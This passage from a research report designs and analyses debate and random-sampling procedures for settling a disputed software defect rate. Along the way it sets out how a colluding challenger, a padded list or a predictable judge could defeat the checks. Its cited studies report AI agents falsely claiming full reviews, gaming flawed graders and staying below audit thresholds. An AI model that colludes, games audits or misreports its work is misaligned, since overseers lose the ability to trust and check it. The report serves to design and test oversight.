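In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest proponent always wins if she answers every sub-claim correctly and stays within the limit. Few real proponents could do that. Suppose 1% of her 9,900 marks are honest mistakes. About 9,800 functions are still sound, so she is right to conclude that at least 9,400 are. But if the judge checks 58 marks and a single false one defeats her, she loses about 44% of the time. Under ordinary acceptance sampling, applied to marks instead of functions, the judge could allow up to four false marks in about 180 checks and keep the risks of rejecting her true conclusion and of accepting a false one at 5% or less each.

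An imperfect judge causes a bigger problem. If the judge wrongly calls 3% of sound functions defective, a proponent who has marked every function correctly loses about 83% of the time over 58 checks. In these proofs, the correct answer is whatever the judge would say, so the proponent could protect herself by marking each function as she expects the judge to rule. She would then be predicting the judge's mistakes instead of reporting defects. With the error-prone judge from earlier, who also misses 20% of defects, she would mark only about 9,620 functions as sound, and her fbs would rise from about 20 to 43.

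Doubly-efficient debate handles random disagreement better, because the proponent can state that 97% of people would call a function sound. It does not correct a mistake that most people make. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about a limited set of questions, or about a random selection of them.

The proofs also assume that both parties accept the rule for combining sub-claims. In the papers example, someone has to decide that a simple majority is the right test. A challenger could reasonably object that 30 of the supporting papers used the same data and should count as one, and drawing papers at random can't settle that objection. For a codebase, the rule includes the definition of a defect, the list of functions and the buyer's limit. Splitting sound functions into smaller ones, as described earlier, would widen the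 proponent's margin even if every function were marked correctly.

Finally, the draws must be independent of the proponent's answers and of one another. The 191 debates in the table are enough only if each one starts with a fresh draw and the proponent can't learn from the previous ones. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the challenger makes the draws, so a challenger who colludes with the proponent could keep choosing sub-claims he knows are true. The judge can prevent this by using a public random number to make the draws. This is easy for a simple threshold because every item marked as sound has the same chance of being drawn. The challenger then only has to argue about the drawn items.

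## A procedure for a disputed defect rate

No published source seems to give a complete procedure for a dispute like the one over the 10,000 functions, but most of the parts exist. The procedure below combines them. The combination and its calculations are original to this report, and nobody has tested them.

1. The buyer decides how to divide the codebase into functions, which inputs are permitted, what counts as a defect and what defect rate is tolerable.
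2. The proponent commits to the code, the list of functions and her marks, which label every function sound or defective. The challenger commits to a list of the functions he says are defective. Neither sees the other's labels before both commitments are public.
3. A random number that neither party controls selects functions for examination.
4. The challenger may submit one objection to each drawn function, ideally an input on which it fails. The proponent may answer. The judge runs the function and rules.
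5. A rule written before the draw turns the rulings into a verdict for one party or a finding that the question is still open.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a similar procedure on a smaller scale. A conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule written by an AI system has any conflicts. She lists every requirement before the conversation starts, checks requirements drawn at random, and accepts the schedule only after a preset number of passes. The AI system can argue, but it can't change what she checks. The claim that a schedule has no conflicts is simpler than a claim about a defect rate, though, because a single conflict refutes it.

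The buyer has to go first because the size of the list affects how much evidence a sample provides. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a checker who can examine only a fixed number of claims in an AI-written document, a few of which are false. As the document grows, it becomes more likely to pass, and passing becomes weaker evidence that it is reliable.

Marks also need checking when nobody means to deceive. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 AI models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had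 opened every file. The proponent should therefore supply a log showing which functions she read.

The judge shouldn't ask an AI model to make the draw. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers told models to send about 1% of customer requests to a human reviewer at random. In one test, four models made 78 selections in 2,304 answers, and every selection followed a simple rule, such as choosing requests whose numbers were divisible by 100. A proponent who knew the rule could number her defective functions so that the rule skipped them.

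Before the dispute, the parties can also run the two checks that Elasky and colleagues recommend, using functions whose status they already know. The first check is whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the second is whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

### Three places to draw from

The judge can draw functions from the whole codebase, from the challenger's list, or from those the proponent marked as sound. The table shows how many draws each option takes to keep the risk of a wrong verdict to about 5% when the proponent claims a defect rate of at most 2% and the challenger claims either 6% or 3%.

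| Where the judge draws | 2% against 6% | 2% against 3% |
|---|---|---|
| The whole codebase | About 240 | About 2,070 |
| The challenger's list, if every entry is right | 3, all defective | 8, all defective |
| The challenger's list, if 90% of entries are right | 7, at least 5 defective | 33, at least 27 defective |
| Functions marked sound, if the proponent makes no mistakes | 72, all sound | 288, all sound |

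The challenger's list is so much cheaper because he has already done the searching. If he lists 600 functions and the codebase has at most 200 defects, at most a third of his list can be right. The chance that three random draws from it are all defective is then at most

200/600 × 199/599 × 198/598 = 3.7%

The thirty examples shown earlier did not disprove the proponent's claim, because she had already conceded up to 200 defects. A list of 600 defects contradicts her claim, and checking a few randomly chosen entries can test whether the list is mostly true.

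An honest challenger will make some mistakes. If 90% of his entries are right, he will still lose 27% of the time with three draws, because at least one will be a sound function. With seven draws and a pass mark of five, he loses only 2.6% of the time. Under the same rule, a list with 200 real defects passes at most 4.5% of the time.

The list's advantage is even larger when the two claims are close, as the last column of the table shows for a list of 300 functions.

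But passing this test only refutes the claim of at most 200 defects. It doesn't establish that there are 600, or that the rate exceeds the buyer's limit of 5%. The challenger's list can show that the rate exceeds 5% only if more than 500 of its entries are real defects. If all 600 are real, 17 draws are enough to confirm this. If 540 are real, the judge needs about 190 draws, because 540 is much closer to 500.

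The third place to sample is the set of functions the proponent marked as sound. Li and colleagues have their challenger draw from this set, much as lawyers sample discarded emails in an elusion test. If the proponent marks 9,800 functions as sound and 600 functions are defective, at least 400 of her marks are false. A sample of 72 marks will include at least one false one 95% of the time. If all 72 functions are sound, the judge can reject the challenger's figure of 600, but not a figure of 300.

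### When the challenger's list isn't enough

A challenger can be right about the rate and still find too few defects to prove it. If he finds only 150 of the 600, the proponent's claim will survive even if the judge confirms every one. If he finds 250 and all of them are real, he can refute the claim in 14 draws.

The pass mark has to match the length of the list. Suppose the opponent lists 250 functions, of which 200 are defective, and there are no other defects. The proponent's claim is true, but she would lose 85% of the time if the pass mark were at least five defective functions in a sample of seven, which was designed for a list of 600.

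Padding the list with sound functions usually hurts the challenger. If he has 250 real defects and adds 350 sound functions to reach 600, he will pass the seven-draw test only about 11% of the time, whereas the list of 250 would have won.

The challenger's list may also be much less accurate than 90%. *One note in three* (2026) examined medical notes written by AI systems. Of 5,898 alleged errors, a review panel upheld only about 10%, and the share ranged from 9% to 19% depending on the reviewers' standard. If a challenger had to list 6,000 functions to include 600 real defects, the judge would need about 140 draws from the list to refute the 2% claim, more than half the number needed when sampling the whole codebase.

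Padding works much better against a judge who makes predictable mistakes. The error-prone judge in the earlier example correctly flags 160 of 200 defective functions and wrongly flags 294 sound ones. A challenger who could identify every function this judge would flag could submit a list of all 454 and win every draw, even though the proponent was right. Correcting for the judge's average error rates would not help, because the challenger chose the sound functions that the judge wrongly flags.

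One defence is to examine fewer functions and spend much more time on each. Checking 240 functions would take 40 hours. In that time, the judge could instead spend more than five hours on each of seven functions, or hire experts to examine those seven. The judge could also require the challenger to supply a failing input for every entry on his list, which would remove most false alarms except those that come from disputes about what the specification permits.

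If the list fails, the judge can draw from the marks or the whole codebase. The failure doesn't prove that the proponent is right, because an honest challenger may have been unable to find enough defects. But the tests have to share one risk limit, as resubmitted versions of the code do. For example, a test of eight draws from the list with a pass mark of six would wrongly refute the 2% claim at most 2% of the time. That would leave a risk of 3% for a later test.

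### Allowing for honest mistakes

If one false mark makes the proponent lose, she can lose over an honest mistake, as the previous section showed. The table shows how often she would lose if she were right that exactly 200 functions are defective but had marked some of the wrong ones.

| False marks among the 9,800 | Chance she loses if one false mark in 72 draws is enough | A fairer test |
|---|---|---|
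| 0 | 0% | 72 draws, no false marks allowed |
| 20 | 14% | 115 draws, one allowed |
| 98 | 52% | 255 draws, five allowed |

The fairer tests keep both risks below 5%. With 98 honest mistakes, the test takes slightly more draws than sampling the whole codebase, so there is no reason to use the marks. The marks save work only if the proponent knows her own defects very well, and the Smyth results suggest that current AI agents often won't.

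An imperfect judge adds to the problem. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, evidence for a claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by

1 / (1 − c(1 − q))

Here q is the largest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c is the smallest chance that the checker performs a check correctly. For the marks, 1 − q is 400/9,800, or about 4.1%. Evidence of 20 is enough for 95% confidence. Reaching it takes 72 passes with a perfect judge and 91 if the judge misses 20% of defects. If the judge also uses half the checks to follow up suspicions raised in the debate, and draws only the other half at random, it takes 182 passes.

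Zhang and colleagues' procedure ends if any check fails, so a judge's false alarms are as damaging here as in the debate protocols described earlier. They point out that every extra check guards against a false claim but gives a true claim another chance to fail.

### Making false marks unprofitable

A party that lies compares what it gains if nobody notices with what it loses if somebody does. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) puts this as an inequality. If V is the gain from an undetected false report, L the penalty for a detected one and p the chance of detection, and if lying takes no more or less effort than honesty, lying doesn't pay when

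p(V + L) ≥ V

For a lie about one particular function and a sample of 240, this gives the earlier figure of about 41 times the gain, or about 51 times if the judge misses 20% of defects.

However, the proponent needs about 400 false marks to win a dispute over 600 defects, not just one. A perfect judge who checks 72 draws will expose at least one of them 95% of the time. The penalty then only has to be a nineteenth of what she gains by winning. She could pay a deposit of that size and forfeit it if she failed the test. If the test allowed for honest mistakes, as in the table, an honest proponent would rarely lose her deposit. But this small penalty would do little to deter a single lie about a critical function.

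Frequent light penalties may deter an AI system in training better than rare heavy ones, though in theory the two work equally well if the average penalty is the same. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small model to score well with a flawed automatic grader. They audited some answers with a better grader and penalized those that the flawed one had greatly overrated, keeping the audit rate multiplied by the penalty size constant. When they audited 2% of answers, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2% of the time, hardly more than the 66.6% with no audits. When they audited 20%, with penalties a tenth as large, the figure was 71.4%.

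Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a few huge fines dominated the training updates. They also found that random audits worked about as well, per audit, as audits of suspicious answers. When they audited suspicious answers, they found weak evidence that the model had learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered an audit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that, in another small model, randomly auditing a quarter of accepted answers and correcting the training rewards was enough to reduce cheating. These experiments didn't involve debate, but they are evidence for making more draws rather than imposing harsher penalties.

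The challenger needs a reason to keep looking, too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. In their basic model, if the solver gains Ω by misbehaving and loses G if the auditor checks, the two are in equilibrium when

chance of a check = Ω/G

If Ω is 1 and G is 10, the auditor checks 10% of the time. Doubling G to 20 cuts this to 5%, but the solver misbehaves just as often, because its honesty at equilibrium depends on the auditor's payoffs. A harsher penalty for the solver therefore mostly makes the auditor check less. Agarwal and colleagues add that training may never settle at this equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards during training.

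They also propose random review, in which the judge examines every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share ρ of those it doesn't. Neither AI system knows which unflagged answers the judge will examine. If the judge finds an error in one, both the solver and the auditor can lose points. So an auditor that stays silent, through laziness or collusion, can't hide every error.

This could save a lot of work when the judge draws from the whole codebase. Suppose the judge draws 240 functions and the challenger, who puts the defect rate at 6%, disputes about 14 of them. The judge hears those and a random tenth of the other 226, about 37 functions in all. Each defect found among the undisputed functions counts as ten, because the judge checks only a tenth of them. A single one would raise the estimated defect rate by about four percentage points, as much as the whole gap between the parties.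 Agarwal and colleagues warn that a low review rate makes estimates this unstable, so checking a tenth is enough only if the challenger misses very few defects.

The minimum review rate must not depend on what the parties report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a model that has to report which factors influenced its decision. If auditors check each factor in proportion to its reported importance, the model does best by reporting that no factor mattered. Giving every factor a fixed minimum chance of review solves this problem. In the codebase, functions that nobody disputes also need a fixed minimum chance of review.

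Random review doesn't deter errors if the judge penalises sound work more often than defective work. Suppose a colluding challenger disputes every sound function and no defective one, and the judge reviews a tenth of the undisputed functions. If the judge recognises 80% of defects and mistakes 10% of sound functions for defective ones, he penalises the proponent for 8% of her defective functions and 10% of her sound ones.

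Agarwal and colleagues tested their adaptive rewards with a 7-billion-parameter coding model in both roles. The share of problems for which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29% under adaptive rewards but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On a separate set of problems, the adaptively trained model submitted wrong programs for 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward, but it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiments didn't test random review, because ordinary software tests scored every program.

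### Testing the procedure

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment in which AI systems debated randomly drawn items to settle a claim about a large artifact. Such an experiment could exist elsewhere, such as on a research forum.

Existing debate experiments do not test this procedure. In the early reading-comprehension tests that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews, the judge saw only short quotations the debaters had chosen from a text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge decides whether one final answer is correct. The closest evidence on sampling comes from the study of medical notes. In a random fifth of the notes, the panel's rate of upheld errors was 10.35%, compared with 10.48% for all the notes. But no opposing parties argued over those errors or tried to influence the sample.

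A direct test would need codebases whose defect rates the researchers know and the judge doesn't. The researchers could take well-tested codebases of several thousand functions and plant defects in 2% of the functions in some and 6% in others. They could check each planted defect as Smyth and colleagues did, by confirming that a model shown only the relevant files reports the defect, and no longer reports it once they have removed it. The researchers would also have to estimate how many defects the codebases already had.

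In every debate, the proponent would argue for 2% and the challenger for 6%, so one of them would always be wrong. The judge would have the same total time under each of these conditions:

| How the judge gets evidence | What the condition would measure |
|---|---|
| The debaters choose examples | How well ordinary debate settles a disputed rate |
| The judge examines a random sample alone | How well sampling works without debate |
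| The debaters argue about the same random sample | What their arguments add |
| The judge draws from the challenger's list | How accurate such lists are and how much time they save |
| The judge draws from the proponent's marks | How often honest mistakes cost her the verdict |

The test should include both human and AI judges, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found a difference between them. In some debates, the researchers should also train or instruct the challenger to pad its list, pick functions the judge tends to misread, or collude with the proponent.

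Fifty codebases at each defect rate would be a reasonable start. If a procedure gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, as designed, it will make more than five mistakes in 50 debates only about 4% of the time. If its real error rate is 20%, it will make five or fewer about 5% of the time. Each codebase provides one verdict, however many functions the judge examines in it. Researchers can easily mistake related items for independent ones, and the title of *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) describes a planted-defect result that disappeared after a correction for this.

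The same study shows why the researchers should also recheck many of the judge's rulings. Its second review of 40 items found no disagreements, but the true disagreement rate could still have been as high as about 7%, which is too imprecise to settle a dispute between 2% and 6%. Bringing that upper limit down to 1% would take about 300 rechecked rulings with no disagreements.
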